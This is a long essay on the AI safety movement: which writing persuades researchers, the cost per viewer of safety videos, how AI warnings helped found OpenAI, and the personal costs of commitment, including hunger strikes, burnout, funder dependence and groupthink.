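Machine-learning researchers are among the readers whose career changes could matter most, and their tastes differ from those of people already in AI safety. In *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) asked 28 researchers with papers at leading conferences to rate how much they liked, agreed with and learned from several introductions to AI safety.

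Gates and Burns report that the researchers liked Jacob Steinhardt's series *More Is Different for AI* best. A talk by Gates about interviews with AI researchers and an article by the researcher Sam Bowman came next. Long arguments by Ajeya Cotra and by Carlsmith, which people in effective altruism admired, came last. The researchers wanted to hear from others in their own field and to see evidence from experiments. They complained about philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

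The study doesn't establish that writers should imitate Steinhardt. Its readers pointed out that his series says very little about existential risk, so researchers may have liked it because they had to accept fewer claims. An article that said nothing about AI risk could have won. Gates's own talk may also have benefited, since the people rating it knew who was running the survey. And the study measured whether researchers enjoyed a text, so it doesn't show whether the text changed their work.

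One reader of the results was alarmed by the exercise and thought people should choose arguments because they are true rather than because they are convincing. Testing which true argument readers can follow seems harmless. But if a writer dropped the part about extinction because readers dislike it, they would end up agreeing with something the writer doesn't think is the main problem.

### What a viewer costs

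In *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025) tried to measure whether YouTube videos about AI risk are worth the money. They estimated the minutes people spent watching each channel and weighted them by how influential the audience is, how well the video gets its message across, and how good they think the message is. They then divided by what the channel had cost, including the value of unpaid time. By their estimate, good channels produce 150–300 weighted minutes per dollar.

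They compare this with about eight minutes per dollar from paying YouTube to promote an existing video. The gap is mostly due to the weights. Robert Miles, the best-known YouTuber on the subject, got about 31.6 million minutes of viewing for an estimated $1 million. That is about 32 minutes per dollar before weighting, or four times what adverts buy. Miles's advantage becomes far larger only because Abramovitch counts a minute of his audience's time as 12 minutes of an average person's.

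Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they knew, and all of them mentioned Miles. Three said they worked in the field because of his videos. Dividing the videos' total cost and viewing time by three gives about $330,000, or 175,000 hours of viewing, for each career Abramovitch heard about. The true figures are probably much lower, because he spoke to so few of the videos' viewers.

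Such estimates can also be badly wrong. One creator wrote that Abramovitch and Chen had undercounted viewing of his short videos tenfold and overstated their cost, and that the right score was 389 instead of 18. Abramovitch accepted that the viewing figures might contain errors but defended the cost estimate, since the creator had left out weeks of unpaid work. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* makes a more basic objection, that minutes of viewing are the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. By that measure, a three-hour podcast that nobody acts on would outscore a five-minute video that leads one good engineer to apply for a job.

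There seem to be no comparable figures for blog posts. If a writer spends 20 hours on an article, values that time at $50 an hour, and gets 500 readers who stay for six minutes each, the article gets three minutes of reading per dollar. That is fewer minutes per dollar than buying adverts for somebody else's video would get. The article would need more than 1,300 readers to match the adverts.

### Warnings that helped to start AI companies

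Some of the people most affected by this writing went on to build AI. In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The following February Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He called the book the best thing he had seen on the subject. In May he emailed Musk that people were almost certain to develop AI anyway, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI with several others that December.

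In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", partly by helping DeepMind raise money and by playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. DeepMind's founders had met Peter Thiel, one of their first big investors, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran. Tallinn also invested in DeepMind, and in 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round. So the community that formed around the blogs supplied money and contacts to the companies its members feared, as well as to the people trying to restrain them.

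Altman's remark was partly a joke at a critic's expense, and it suits him to suggest that his critics share the blame. DeepMind's founders wanted to build powerful AI long before they met Thiel, and Google was already spending heavily on it in 2015. Somebody would probably have built something like ChatGPT even if *Superintelligence* had never been written. But Altman's blog post and email date from the months before OpenAI existed, so they are better evidence of his reasons than most people's recollections. He accepted the warning, decided that nobody could stop the technology, and concluded that he should build it. Coxon describes much the same reasoning at Anthropic.

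Writing that describes a technology as very dangerous also describes it as very powerful, and writers can't control which of the two a reader will remember. After *Situational Awareness* came out, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund with the same name to bet on the growth he had predicted, and by 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion. One of Field's experts, asked what was wrong with the passage they had read, complained that the United States was restricting AI while enemy nations overtook it.

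Altman's blog post also shows that publishing an opinion does little to commit a writer to acting on it. He wrote that the technology might destroy the world, and within a year he was helping to develop it. Critics still quote the post against him, which is of some use to the public. Publishing can also make people less willing to change their minds, the opposite of what Carlini hopes for when he writes down what would change his. Someone with a large audience that agrees with them has more to lose by admitting a mistake.

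Bergal accepts that recruiting people to a cause can empower some who make matters worse, but thinks the benefits have clearly been greater. That may be right, though someone whose job is to fund such work is likely to think so. We can't know how the last 20 years would have gone without the blogs. There is fairly good evidence that writing changed what some people work on, including people on both sides.

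### What a new writer can expect

Bergal warns that most people who produce books, blogs and videos shouldn't expect to reach many people, and that a small number of these works account for most of the influence. If articles led to career changes at the same rate as Miles's videos, it would take about 3,500 articles like the one with 500 readers to produce one career change that Abramovitch heard about. If he missed nine out of ten career changes, it would take 350 articles to produce one. Readers of a well-aimed article may be more likely to act than viewers of an average video, but probably not hundreds of times more likely.

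A writer is more likely to influence readers whom nobody else is reaching. The newcomers at Harvard changed their minds most, and the researchers in Gates and Burns's study wanted to hear from people who did the same work. A nurse who explains to other nurses how a hospital could lose control of its AI systems starts with some trust from them that Yudkowsky doesn't have. She also has less competition than someone writing a general introduction to superintelligence.

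Readers are more likely to accept an argument with fewer steps. If each reader has an 80% chance of accepting each step, 64% will accept an argument with two steps and 33% will accept one with five. Nanda suggests leaving out the philosophy of future generations and arguing only that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, since that would be enough to justify working on it. But commenters on his post pointed out that a reader also needs to believe that somebody has a sensible plan for reducing the risk, and that a reader who already works on another neglected problem needs a reason to prefer this one.

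An article also has more effect if it leads readers to someone they can talk to. Hobbhahn, Nanda and Wu all needed that after reading something. Bergal thinks small events and courses can change careers even when they aren't exceptionally good, which is rarely true of writing. Someone with 50 readers in one city might achieve more by inviting them to dinner than by finding another 500 readers.

Public writing is most likely to change the writer's own career. Writing about a problem shows people whether they understand it, and it gives employers something to judge them by. While Ryan Kidd was a fellow at MATS, he sent one of its organisers a document explaining how he would improve the programme. The organisers invited him to join them, and he has helped run it since late 2022.

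## How far should personal commitment go?

A person worried about AI can give $50 a month to a charity, go on hunger strike outside an AI company, or do something in between. A donor can cancel at any time, but a long hunger strike can cause permanent injury or death, so a striker needs much better grounds than a donor for thinking that they are right and that the act will help.

### From a monthly donation to a hunger strike

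Small donors rarely make the news, and there seems to be no well-documented recent case of someone whose whole commitment to AI safety is a monthly gift. Pledges get more attention because they are public promises about future money. Members of Giving What We Can usually promise a tenth of their income. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) values that 80% at $112 billion. The co-founders would still have about $28 billion, an average of $4 billion each, so a nurse who gives away a tenth of her salary would probably notice the loss more.

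Changing careers is a bigger step, but people can often reverse it. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join an outside evaluator, could probably find another job at an AI company if he changed his mind.

Leaving university without a degree is harder to undo. Alice Blair enrolled at MIT in 2023 and left because she feared she "might not be alive to graduate". According to Futurism's *AGI In the Sky*, she now works as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety and has no plans to go back. Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate who was active in its AI safety club, sympathises with such decisions. He argues that if AI will automate your career by the end of the decade, each year at university uses up one of the few years you have left to work. That is true only if the forecast is right, and a student who takes a year's leave can act on the same forecast and still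 return if it is wrong. Blair found work in the field, but nobody seems to have counted how many students left over AI and failed to find such work.

Elliot Callender, 22, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on 23 November 2026. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reports that Callender wanted the company to stop training AI, spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty, and put a message headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products. He was on his tenth day when *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) described the protest on 2 December.

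Hunger strikes attract attention, but there is no sign yet that they change what AI companies do. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter spent 30 days outside the same building, taking only vitamins and electrolytes. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) reports that several news sites covered his strike and that it inspired another outside Google DeepMind's London office. Neither company responded.

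Other protesters have marched or blocked doors. About a hundred people stood in the rain outside Anthropic on 19 November, the day it went public, according to AFP's *'We don’t want to die'* (2026). Pho (2026) reports in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* that police arrested some demonstrators there that day. Pho also sees a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures. Someone can think the danger is extreme and still doubt that blocking a door would reduce it, so this gap isn't necessarily hypocrisy.

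### Distress and burnout

The most relevant figures on distress come from a survey that Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement website Clearer Thinking, discussed on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. They worked on existential risk, animal welfare or building the effective altruism community, and most were aged 25 to 45.

| Reported difficulty | Share |
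|---|---|
| Trouble switching off from work | 68% |
| Feeling like an impostor | 60% |
| Some experience of burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry about the work | 54% |
| Had considered cutting back or leaving | 45% |

About half (52%) said such difficulties made them at least moderately less effective, but very few seemed to have clinical depression or an anxiety disorder.

With so few respondents, each figure could be wrong by about ten points even if the sample were random, which it wasn't. People who are struggling have more reason to answer a survey about it, while those who had already quit were probably not asked. The survey also can't show that thinking about catastrophe caused the distress. When *Nature* surveyed about 7,600 postdoctoral researchers in 2020, 51% had considered leaving science because of work-related mental health concerns. Long hours and insecure jobs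 may explain much of the strain in both groups.

Evidence from climate science is also thin. *A scoping review of the impact of eco-distress and coping with distress* (Calabria and Marks, 2024) found only about 20 relevant publications, three of which analysed the same collection of letters. In one survey it describes, 92 of 233 scientists from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change replied. Of those, 61% had felt anxiety, grief or distress because of climate change, and 21% had such feelings frequently. Some climate scientists coped by separating their work from the rest of their lives, and many reported hope as well as fear. Greenberg likewise thinks work on a major risk can give people a sense of meaning and a community.

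The most serious harm appears only in individual stories. Sam Kirchner, who helped start the protest group Stop AI, disappeared in November 2025 after a violent dispute with its leader. Friends told reporters he had been under great stress and was consumed by the thought that AI might harm his sister. According to Morgan, he was still missing in February 2026. Outsiders can't tell how much his fear of AI contributed.

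### Money, friends and funders

Nobody seems to have measured how much income people lose by moving into AI safety. Some give up a great deal, as Coxon did when he left Anthropic two months before his shares vested. Others find they can't go back. One person left work with children for a career they hoped would do more good. They wrote that it went badly for years, and that they could no longer do their old job as well as before.

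The evidence on friendships is also anecdotal. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* is an essay by someone who spent a summer at Constellation, an office that many AI safety organisations share. People there could work, live and spend their weekends with others in the field. One newcomer who had been fairly sure of making a major life change burned out quickly and moved back towards a more conventional career. A programme manager suggested that people find it hard to stop working when they think their work might prevent extinction. The writer planned about twenty interviews on how the work affects relationships, and expected to worry less if the first ten suggested that most were fine.

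Many people in the field also depend on a single funder. By Manifund's figures, Coefficient Giving provided about 70% of philanthropic money for AI safety in 2025, and will provide about 54% in 2026. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* argues that it gives at least ten times as much as almost any other funder. Its lead is shrinking as Longview Philanthropy and the OpenAI Foundation expand their giving. Manifund expects Longview to give $350 million in 2026. But the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI, and Anthropic's staff may soon be large donors too. A researcher who wants both companies to stop could depend for their next grant on people who own shares in one of them.

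### Does a career in existential risk distort judgement?

In *Why you shouldn't build your career around existential risk*, the writer Alexey Guzey argues that people who are paid to work on a problem lose their jobs if it goes away, so they have a reason to keep believing in it. He asks what would become of Yudkowsky's career if AI turned out not to be an existential threat. He also thinks that talented people who might have cured diseases or made great art are wasting their time on frightening thought experiments. He makes an exception for a giant asteroid due to hit the Earth in ten years, because people would deal with it and then move on.

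The incentive is real, but in public health it hasn't stopped paid professionals from finishing their work. The World Health Organization began an intensified campaign against smallpox in 1967, the last natural case occurred in 1977, and the staff had to find other work. Polio fits Guzey's argument better. An American charity now called the March of Dimes paid for much of the work on the first successful polio vaccine. Having helped to achieve its original purpose, it switched to birth defects in 1958 instead of closing.

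The record of nuclear arms control is harder to interpret. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now. Professional negotiators and inspectors contributed to the decline, though the end of the Cold War probably mattered more. Szilard's Council for a Livable World is still raising money after more than 60 years, as Guzey would predict, but anyone would expect that while thousands of warheads remain.

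Nobody can count AI risk the way health workers count smallpox cases or inspectors count warheads, so outsiders have no similar way to tell whether it is shrinking. A safety researcher could overstate the risk for decades without anyone being able to prove it, which makes Guzey's objection stronger against AI safety than against public health. The objection applies at least as strongly to people whose shares in AI companies would lose value if the risk were real.

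The usual reply to Guzey is that people seldom stay focused on a problem for long unless they are paid to work on it. In June 1982 about a million people gathered in New York to protest against the nuclear arms race. The movement had shrunk greatly by the end of the decade, although tens of thousands of warheads remained. One movement isn't enough to settle the question, and no study seems to compare how long paid and unpaid people stay with a cause. But volunteers have to earn a living, so few can spend months testing an AI model.

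Guzey's exception for the asteroid suggests a compromise. Someone who thinks the most dangerous period for AI will come within a few years can treat the work as a project with an end date and keep up another profession to return to. Carlini did something similar when he promised to stay at Anthropic for only a year.

### Borrowed estimates

A close community can become very sure of something that few of its members have checked. Suppose that *n* people estimate the risk from AI, and that the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*. Averaging their estimates is only as accurate as averaging *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. If *r* is 0.1, averaging 100 estimates is about as accurate as averaging nine independent ones, and if *r* is 0.5, it is about as accurate as averaging two. People who read the same essays and eat lunch together probably make many of the same errors. The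 community's average is also likely to be high because people who found the arguments unconvincing mostly didn't join.

Members can even be wrong about what the others believe. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that people active in effective altruism considered AI risk less promising than global health or animal welfare, though they had predicted that their community would favour AI risk and existential risk. In AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, researchers overestimated how much their colleagues valued high intelligence. This is pluralistic ignorance, as in the smoke-filled room experiment. A newcomer who adopts what everyone seems to think may end up with a view that most members don't hold.

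Many people are also unsure of their estimates. Kestin and Soares report that before Soares's talk at Harvard, audience members rated their confidence in their own figures at an average of 2.72 out of 5. Someone that unsure can reasonably give weight to what better-informed people think, but would be mistaken to then count their own borrowed figure as further evidence that the experts are right.

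### Keeping a commitment revisable

People can avoid borrowing an estimate by writing down their own, with reasons, before asking anyone else. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students factual questions and let some of them see the others' answers. Those students' answers became more alike without becoming more accurate as a group. Joshua Becker and colleagues found in 2017 that discussion can improve a group's estimates if nobody has much more influence than anyone else. A field with a few famous writers and one dominant funder doesn't meet that condition very well.

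A person can also use if-then statements like Carlini's to decide in advance when to stop. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports that Callender said he would end his strike if any one of eight conditions were met. According to Davis, he would also stop if his health fell below limits he had set, or if he found a better use for his time. Deciding in advance has some experimental support. In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw found that people put less money into a failing product if they had set a minimum target for it beforehand. Nobody seems to have tested whether the method helps people change their minds about a catastrophic risk.

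The case for keeping savings and outside friends rests only on common sense. Someone with a year's living expenses in the bank is freer to criticise their funder, or to conclude that the risk is smaller than they thought. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* suggests that friends and relatives who knew a person beforehand may notice changes that newer colleagues miss. Those friends and relatives may also dismiss a good argument because it seems strange, so their doubts are a reason to recheck one's reasoning rather than to give up.

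Limits on working hours have the best evidence, though none of it comes from AI safety. In 2021 the World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization estimated that people who work at least 55 hours a week have a 35% higher risk of stroke than those who work 35 to 40. Using records of British munitions workers in the First World War, the economist John Pencavel found that those who worked 70 hours a week produced little more than those who worked 56. Research is different from making shells, but a tired researcher can also make mistakes that take more time to fix than the extra hours added. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Positive effects of EA on mental health* advises people to maintain boundaries and build up support even while things are going well, which is sensible because both may be much harder to do after burning out.
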